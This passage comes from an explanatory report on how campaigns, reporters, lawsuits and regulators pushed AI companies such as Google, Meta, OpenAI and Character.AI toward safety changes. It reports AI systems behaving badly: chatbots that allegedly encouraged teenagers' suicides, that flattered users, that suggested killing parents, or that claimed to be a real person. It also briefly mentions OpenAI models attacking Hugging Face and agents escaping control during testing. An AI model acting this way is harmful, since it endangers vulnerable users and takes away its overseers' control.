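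The bill closely resembles the institute's two appeals, which called for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. But Sanders and Casar also had more recent reasons to act. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning two weeks before the bill. Sanders and Casar may have taken their proposals from the earlier campaigns and seen them as more urgent after these events.

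The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Even if its sponsors reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, Trump could veto it. The day before they presented the bill, he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

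PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, also wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI. In 2025, its British branch made the much smaller demand that Google keep a promise.

Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes two of them. Under the first, developers would assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the second, they would explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part. Neither passage sets a deadline for publishing the results, so PauseAI accuses Google of breaking the first commitment only in spirit, but the second explicitly.

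The dispute was about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The table shows Google's later disclosures alongside the pressure it faced at the time.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | Pressure on Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 April | Said that a report was "forthcoming" and that the model was still "experimental" | Questions from reporters |
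| 16 April | Published a short model card that mentioned no outside testing | Critical press coverage |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific tests and mentioned unnamed outside testers | Criticism that the card was thin |
| June | Published a longer technical report, without naming the testers | PauseAI's protest on 30 June |
| 29 August | Named three outside testers and said when the British government's testers received the model | Letter from 60 parliamentarians and questions from TIME |

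The model card came out more than two months before both the protest and the parliamentarians' letter, so neither can have caused it. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) says that Google published the card "under pressure". If so, the pressure came mainly from reporters and outside experts. A week before the card appeared, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had been promising one since 2 April.

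That coverage may have hastened the card, but Google said it had planned to publish one anyway. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were limited trials and that a card would follow at the full launch. Her description of a limited trial is hard to accept because, as TIME reported, Google had offered the model days earlier to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

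Google's delay alone does not show how much difference the press made, because a company might publish late, or not at all, for other reasons. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, as long as Google took with its first card. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August.

### What the parliamentarians obtained

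About 100 people were expected at PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* describes a mock trial held outside the offices. PauseAI's volunteers also emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

The signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, some of them from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked Google to do the following:

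- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced models. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it said that AISI had received the model only after its release, so AISI's tests could not have influenced Google's decision to launch.

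This was a real but small concession. Google did not answer reporters' questions about AISI in April, but it answered them when TIME asked about the parliamentarians' letter. It named testers for one model but gave no timetable or new definition of deployment.

Google came closer to meeting the demands with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro. It launched the model as a preview in November 2025 and published a model card the same day. Google said it had given AISI early access, and it again named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside assessors.

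The campaign may have contributed to that change, but new laws gave Google another reason to prepare its reports earlier. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires developers to publish a report no later than the release of a new frontier model. The largest developers must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Since January 2026, a delay like the one in March 2025 could break California law.

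### Cheap demands and costly ones

On any plausible estimate, the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter would cost a lab vastly more than the safety report requested from Google. As an invented example, if bad publicity would cost a lab $5 million in lost customers and recruits, the lab would save money by publishing a report that costs $500,000 to prepare, but not by accepting a pause that costs $1 billion. A lab that paused alone would also fall behind its rivals. If they all paused, each would lose less, but each would need to know that the others had really stopped.

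Compliance with the pause was also harder to check. The Future of Life Institute insisted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its call was specific and did not cover all AI research. But the letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, and the FAQs to "larger" ones. A small new model can outperform a large old one, so the two rules would stop different projects. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and outsiders could not see what the labs were training. By contrast, anyone online could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card.

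The two results differed largely because of how much each campaign asked of companies and how easily outsiders could check compliance, but these factors don't explain the whole difference. A timetable for safety reports would have asked little of Google and been easy to check, yet Google did not promise one. Google could have named AISI in April with almost no difficulty, except that this might have led people to ask the embarrassing question of when AISI had received the model. Google had also made a public promise that its critics could quote, whereas no lab had promised to pause. Two campaigns are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

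Campaigners who made personal sacrifices still failed to win costly concessions from AI companies. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London and asked Hassabis to say publicly that his lab would stop if the others did. Neither company agreed. A hunger strike shows that the campaigner is willing to suffer, but it does the company little harm unless customers, staff or politicians respond.

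### Changing opinion over years

Campaigners can reply that a lab's immediate answer is the wrong measure of a campaign's success. PauseAI calls a moratorium its ultimate goal and describes the demand for safety reports as a way to set a precedent while the risks are still relatively low. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). The marchers asked the chief executives to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules.

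Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, makes the longer argument in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*. The climate movement spent decades building local groups before Greta Thunberg's school strike drew in millions of students in 2018 and 2019. Movements often grow after a disaster or injustice, which amplifies a message that campaigners have already developed. On this view, a petition that fails today can still prepare supporters and proposals for a later crisis. (A later section covers research on whether radical protests help more moderate campaigners.)

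The attack on Hugging Face partly fits that pattern. A bill containing both of the Future of Life Institute's main demands followed it, and in July 2026 lab employees published their own letter calling for slower development (covered in a later section). However, the marches are still tiny compared with the climate movement's, and signatures mostly come from people who already agree. The argument is also hard to disprove if campaigners can always say that success needs more time. A better test would be whether voters start choosing candidates based on their position on AI, which would give politicians a reason to act even when the companies object.

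## Chatbots and teenagers: reporters, lawsuits and users

Campaigners for a pause mostly warned about harm that AI might do later, but from 2024 onwards, parents sued chatbot companies over children who had already died. Reporters, politicians and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took up the subject. OpenAI, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Character.AI (whose app lets people talk to invented characters) then introduced a series of restrictions.

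| Date | Safety change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | A mother in Florida sued over her son's death the same day |
| Early August 2025 | Meta deletes rules that allowed romantic talk with children | A Reuters reporter asked about the rules |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls | The Raine family had sued hours earlier |
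| 2 September 2025 | Meta stops its chatbots from discussing suicide or romance with teenagers | Reuters had published the rules on 14 August, and a senator opened an investigation the next day |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages (it began in January 2026) | The FTC had opened an inquiry five days earlier |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Adam Raine's father had testified in the Senate on 16 September |
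| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Two senators had proposed a bill on chatbots and children the day before |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | A trial over child safety on its platforms was about to open in New Mexico |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | More families had sued, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public |

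Every change followed some form of pressure, but pressure was so frequent from mid-August 2025 that a change on almost any date would have followed some. Meta's deletion is easier to explain because the only new pressure was a reporter's questions.

### Meta's rules and a reporter's questions

In 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters saw Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. In two reports on 14 August, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, he quoted a rule that allowed the chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Staff and contractors used the rules when training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

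Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had deleted the passages on romance with children after Horwitz asked about them but before he published. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

This decision isolates the effect of publicity better than most. Meta's own staff had already approved in writing everything Horwitz told the company about its rules, and what had changed was that the public was about to read them. Meta also seems to have been moving toward looser restrictions. Two people who had worked on the chatbots told Reuters that in 2024 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the companions boring.

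Perhaps no senior executive had ever read the passages. If so, the questions drew their attention to an overlooked rule that they disliked, which is agenda-setting. If the executives did know about the rule, they gave in to the prospect of a scandal.

Earlier attention to Meta's chatbots had achieved less. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, and in 2025 his office complained that Meta had still not answered serious questions about young people's mental health. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. Horwitz, however, could quote written permission for the kind of bad behaviour that a company can otherwise dismiss as a malfunction.

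The concession was narrow, because Meta kept rules that let its chatbots give false information and conduct romantic role-play with adults. Horwitz's second report was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. He died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address. Meta's rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people. Four months after his death, the same chatbot was still proposing dates to a Reuters reporter.

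Meta made broader changes after the reports were published. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced a Senate investigation the next morning (*'Kids Deserve Protection'*, 2025). On 2 September, according to Saudi Gazette, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance. By then, Meta was also facing politicians who could demand documents, so these later changes are weaker evidence of what publicity alone can do.

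### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's plans

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) presents the family's case that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out. OpenAI denies responsibility.

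The suit also concerns a release decision. The family's lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to launch it before a competing Google product.

Within hours of the filing, OpenAI promised parental controls in a post that did not name the family (Republic World, *Moment of Reckoning For AI Giant, Family Sues OpenAI*). A week later, it said parents would have the controls "within the next month" (The Express Tribune, *Open AI adds parental controls after teen suicide lawsuit*, 2025). Parents would be able to link their account to their child's, switch off features and receive an alert if the child seemed to be in acute distress (Yu, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls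 following family's lawsuit*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed the plan as "vague promises to do better". But OpenAI met its deadline and launched the controls on 29 September (NTD, *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls to ChatGPT Following Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, 2025).

OpenAI had probably done some of the thinking before the suit, because such a system takes time to design. Early in August it had announced break reminders and work on recognising distress. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak sooner. The cases probably affected more than the timing of the post, because OpenAI does not seem to have publicly promised parental controls before that day, and a company can put off a plan for years if it hasn't set a date.

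It's less clear that lawsuits led to ChatGPT for Teens a year later. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stronger safety protections and more controls for parents. But most of the features already existed, according to SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*. The new ones were mainly homework reminders, scheduled study hours, alerts about eating disorders and stricter rules against the chatbot pretending to have feelings. The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, which relays a Financial Times report, mentions both the lawsuits and a possible record share offering within a year. An offering would give OpenAI a reason, apart from the lawsuits, to publicize what it is doing for children.

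### Character.AI gives up its teenage chats

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, and the company announced limits on sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, which made the threat of damages more serious.

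Other families sued. In one Texas case, a chatbot had allegedly suggested to a teenager that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November but could still make videos and stories with the characters. Until the ban took effect, they could chat for at most two hours a day.

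Character.AI gave up more than Meta or OpenAI had. The rule affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The loss of revenue may have been smaller, since the app is mostly free. But a lawsuit also threatens a start-up more, because a verdict that Meta could easily pay might bankrupt it. In the earlier formula, *L* was very large compared with the size of the company.

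Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a defendant has little reason to credit the people suing it. The company had made smaller changes for a year while the first suit was under way. It went much further once regulators and senators were involved, so their pressure probably mattered, although much of their evidence came from the lawsuits.

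### Attorneys general, the FTC and the courts

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raine family sued, 44 state attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies. They cited Meta's rules and warned that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly harming children. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so unlike reporters, they could back their warning with legal action. Two of them also had power over OpenAI's restructuring, which the next section covers. In December, a similar group asked the companies to let independent auditors examine their chatbots for harmful flattery and delusional answers.

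The FTC opened its inquiry on 11 September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots, what they did to protect children and how they made money from users' attention. It used its power to compel companies to supply information for a study. The FTC cannot fine anyone through such a study, but it can use what it learns to open a case.

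In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements let the companies avoid a trial and a ruling on whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's suicide. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

In March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and told investors they were among the top risks to its business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By August, families of people killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had also sued. According to The Insider's article, the teenage attacker had told ChatGPT about violent intentions, and OpenAI had blocked the account but had not contacted the police.

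Some safeguards are now a legal duty. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company cannot drop these safeguards as freely as Google deleted its pledge on weapons.

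### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some adults wanted OpenAI to bring back a chatbot it had removed. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had become attached to its warm and often flattering manner, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. They complained on social media and in a public question session with Altman, and some said they would cancel their subscriptions. On 8 August Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, who had it back within a week.

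These users could believably threaten to cancel their $20 monthly subscriptions because they would lose almost nothing and could switch to another chatbot at once. OpenAI could also give in easily, since it still had the model and only needed to keep running it. It restored GPT-4o to subscribers but not to people on the free version, who had no subscription to cancel. This is consistent with OpenAI worrying about lost revenue, though it may also have wanted to limit the cost of running an extra model.

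The second protest failed to save GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite petitions and renewed complaints. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which was at most 800,000 of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users. If all of them had paid $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month. Many would have stayed, so the threat of cancellations was much weaker than in August.

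Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier. The Raines and other families blamed that model in particular, partly for the agreeable manner that its admirers missed. But OpenAI said it was retiring the model because few people used it, and there is no direct evidence that the lawsuits influenced the decision.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many users. He said OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotic conversations for verified adults from December. OpenAI then delayed the feature to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely that March.

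The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI's outside advisers feared users would form unhealthy attachments, and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". It also reported that some employees could not see how erotica served the company's mission, and that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

The feature also had technical problems. Models trained on sexual material sometimes produced illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. OpenAI's system for estimating ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If 100 of every 1,000 users were under 18 and the error rate were the same for everyone, the system would let 10 minors into the adult mode and shut out 90 adults. Making the system stricter would keep out more minors but also more adults.

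Altman had publicly promised the feature, which is reasonable evidence that something changed OpenAI's mind. The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. But OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, the same week, which suggests that it was cutting side projects in general. The advisers and staff may have persuaded managers that the feature was harmful, or the engineers may have persuaded them that it did not work. The public seems to have influenced the decision mostly indirectly, through the lawsuits that made another scandal more expensive.

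OpenAI said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding on an adult mode for ChatGPT. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Testing the safeguards

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates products for families and campaigns for child-safety laws, has tested ChatGPT several times. In October 2025, a few weeks after the parental controls arrived, it found that ChatGPT's safeguards had improved but still rated the chatbot "High Risk" for teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2025). In a later test of four companies' chatbots, it acknowledged progress on suicide prevention but found that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders and psychosis.

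Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) offers a better test, because it examined ChatGPT just before ChatGPT for Teens launched and again afterwards. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch, on accounts mostly registered as teenagers'. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which mental-health prompts called for a referral to a hotline, a doctor or similar help. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give a referral in more than a quarter of those cases. It reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person.

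The parental alerts did worse. Testers opened more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few messages. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, yet no parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that it can only send alerts after two accounts have been linked for about three hours. That could explain only some of the failures, because some accounts had been linked for longer.

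Four alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after it came within an hour of testing on those topics. So alerts may now arrive faster, at least for teenagers who often discuss these topics. A teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after months of homework questions may still not trigger an alert. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on teenagers and families, told the Financial Times that the company has to weigh a teenager's privacy against the severity of the possible harm.

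Teenagers who claim to be adults may never get these protections. OpenAI had said it would use the under-18 version when it was unsure of someone's age, according to BrainAI Pro's *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025). But accounts that testers registered as belonging to adults never switched to it, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

Common Sense Media rated the new version an "Unacceptable Risk", a worse grade than in October 2025. This does not show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous, because the new rating combined general use with mental-health support, which the organisation had already rated unacceptable in November 2025. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests. Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new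 version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one on alerts, friend-like behaviour and homework.

Tests with invented teenagers show whether a safeguard works as parents would expect, though they cannot measure how many real teenagers come to harm. A parent who relies on alerts that don't arrive may watch a child less closely than before.

Character.AI's rule is simpler, but it also depends on knowing who is under 18. The company promised a new system for checking ages when it announced the rule. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the checks would work. Apparently before the rule took effect, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily enter a false age. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the rule a "good first step" but worried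 about teenagers who would suddenly lose a chatbot they depended on. She also pointed out that the company had not changed the design features that create such dependence in both adults and children.

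## Regulators who can refuse permission: ChatGPT in Italy, OpenAI's restructuring and Grok

The attorneys general who warned chatbot companies about children in August 2025 would have had to go to court to force a change. An authority is in a stronger position when a company needs its permission to go ahead, because the authority can wait while the company loses time or money. Italy's data protection authority had that advantage in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. The attorneys general of Delaware and California nearly had it in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. In January 2026, three governments blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and others threatened penalties after it produced sexualised images of real people.

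### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate provisional limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). This amounted to a ban, since ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported, and the company blocked access from Italy.

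Press coverage helped prompt the case. According to the Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened it on its own initiative after news reports about the fault. Reporters could embarrass OpenAI, but they could not shut it out of the Italian market as the authority could.

The negotiation began within days. OpenAI emailed on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order. The authority answered on 11 April with a list of nine measures, set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April:

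- publish a notice explaining how OpenAI uses personal data to train its models, including data about people who have never used ChatGPT
- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted
- show users the privacy notice before they register
- stop claiming that its contract with users allowed it to train on their data, and rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", another legal ground, instead
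- let users refuse to have their conversations used for training, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest
- ask Italian users their age and turn away those who say they are under 18

OpenAI could complete the other two measures after the service returned. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. It also had to submit a plan by 31 May for a system to verify users' ages and exclude children under 13 and teenagers without a parent's consent. The system had to be in use by 30 September.

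ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's claim that it had fulfilled the authority's conditions.

Some of the changes reached people outside Italy. The authority had required the tools for objecting and for correcting errors "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could offer them more widely. ANSA (2023) quoted the authority as saying that OpenAI had given additional information to Europeans, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and in some cases to people outside Europe. DW also said the new transparency and rights applied to European users. The age question was a condition only for Italy. On 25 April OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian demands played a part, but OpenAI may already have been building the setting for its other customers.

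OpenAI probably conceded because other countries might copy Italy, not because of the money it was losing there. When the authority later fined it €15 million, OpenAI complained that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which would put that revenue at only about €750,000 to €800,000. But the authority had acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies throughout the European Union, and Europe's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. In the earlier formula, *L* was the possible loss of the whole European market, and *C* was the modest cost of some notices, forms and settings.

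The fine was less successful than the order. The authority decided on it in November 2024 and announced it that December, 20 months after ChatGPT had returned. OpenAI called it disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The order had secured the main changes the authority wanted within four weeks, before anyone had established whether OpenAI had broken the law. That speed is useful if people are at risk, but a company may also comply with an order that a court would later have rejected.

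### What OpenAI needed from two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring concerned who would control the company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The corporation would run OpenAI, and the nonprofit that had controlled OpenAI would hire its own staff and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

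Investors wanted the change. In late 2024, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Investors in such a business could own shares without a cap on their profits.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have asked a court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, so Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, represented its beneficiaries, whom OpenAI defines as all of humanity. California's Rob Bonta supervised the charitable assets that OpenAI held in his state. OpenAI did not need a licence from either of them, but even a lawsuit that it eventually won might have delayed its funding for a long time, so it wanted them to promise not to object.

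Former OpenAI employees and charities tried to influence how the two officials used this power. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking them to intervene. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, made a similar appeal. The campaigners could not block the restructuring themselves, but they could give the officials legal arguments and inside knowledge.

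On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

This is some of the strongest evidence of outside influence on OpenAI. The company had published a plan to do the opposite, dropped it during the two reviews, and named the officials when it explained why. An official's press release is weak evidence of her own success, but OpenAI's account agrees with this one. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion also put pressure on the company, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit.

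The campaigners' influence is harder to measure. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans, six months before the open letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. The letter may have affected what she and Bonta asked for. The outcome met many of the campaigners' demands, but the two offices had their own lawyers, and Delaware had also hired a financial adviser, so they could have reached the same terms without the campaigners.

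### The terms of October 2025

Negotiations over the details took nearly six more months. In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with OpenAI's first plan.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | No more than a minority shareholder's | Appoints the corporation's directors, can remove them, and has approval rights over safety and security decisions |
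| Does the mission come before profit? | No | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Almost none over the business | Regular meetings, and terms they can enforce |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, or 26% |
| Nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence | None | None beyond its powers over safety and appointments |

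OpenAI gave up less than it might appear from the table, because its investors still got most of what they wanted. Their profits were no longer capped, and two months after the agreement the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Keeping the nonprofit in control hurt OpenAI far less than losing the restructuring would have. The campaigners judged the result much better than the first plan but worse than the structure OpenAI had before.

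The attorneys general also had a reason to settle, because blocking the deal might have driven away a large employer. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded in its agreement with OpenAI that the company provided thousands of jobs and contributed more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving them.

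### What the Safety and Security Committee can do about a release

Under the agreements, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Suppose OpenAI's tests put a new model below the "High" threshold for cyberattacks, and the chief executive approves a launch. The committee could still refuse, for example because it distrusted the tests or had noticed a danger that the thresholds do not cover. It could hold the model until staff added a safeguard. The committee's members would have to ignore a $50 million loss from the delay, because on safety and security they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The corporation's directors must follow the same rule.

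The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. The agreement with California also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. This gives the committee much more power than an adviser whose recommendations management can reject.

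But the committee already had this power before the attorneys general acted. The California agreement says that the committee "has and will continue to have" it, and refers to a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI had not published. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Independent as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the agreements largely confirm the committee's existing authority. The attorneys general made that authority harder to take away, because OpenAI must now tell them in advance of any material change to it, and they can go to court if the company breaks the terms.

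Kolter said the committee could "request delays" of a release until certain safeguards were in place, but under the agreements it can require a delay. He may have been speaking loosely, or the committee may prefer to ask, which may be enough if managers know it can insist.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee has used this power. Kolter declined to say whether it had halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems explained the decision in public. The committee may have been involved, but outsiders could not distinguish an order from the committee from a decision by management.

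There are several reasons to doubt that the committee would defy the chief executive. Its other three members also sit on OpenAI's board, and in November 2025 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the corporation. The same people would therefore have to put the mission first in some meetings and consider shareholders in others. Not For Private Gain also points out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the corporation's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed. Part-time directors also need their own staff to check the work of a company with thousands of employees. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

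Weissman's argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a veto can influence decisions without anyone using it. Staff who expect the committee to refuse a poorly tested model may test it better before they ask. Outsiders would need the committee's records to find out whether this happens. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written reasons at the time of each important decision, so that they could check later whether the members had considered only the mission.

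The committee's power is also clearer for releases than for earlier stages. The committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure named in the agreements is halting a release. The agreements do not specify whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing.

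### California returns to court

The October 2025 agreement did not prevent California from suing OpenAI 13 months later, because under its terms it has no effect on any other litigation. Before suing, Bonta used his power to subpoena information from the company. He announced the subpoena at the end of September 2026, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

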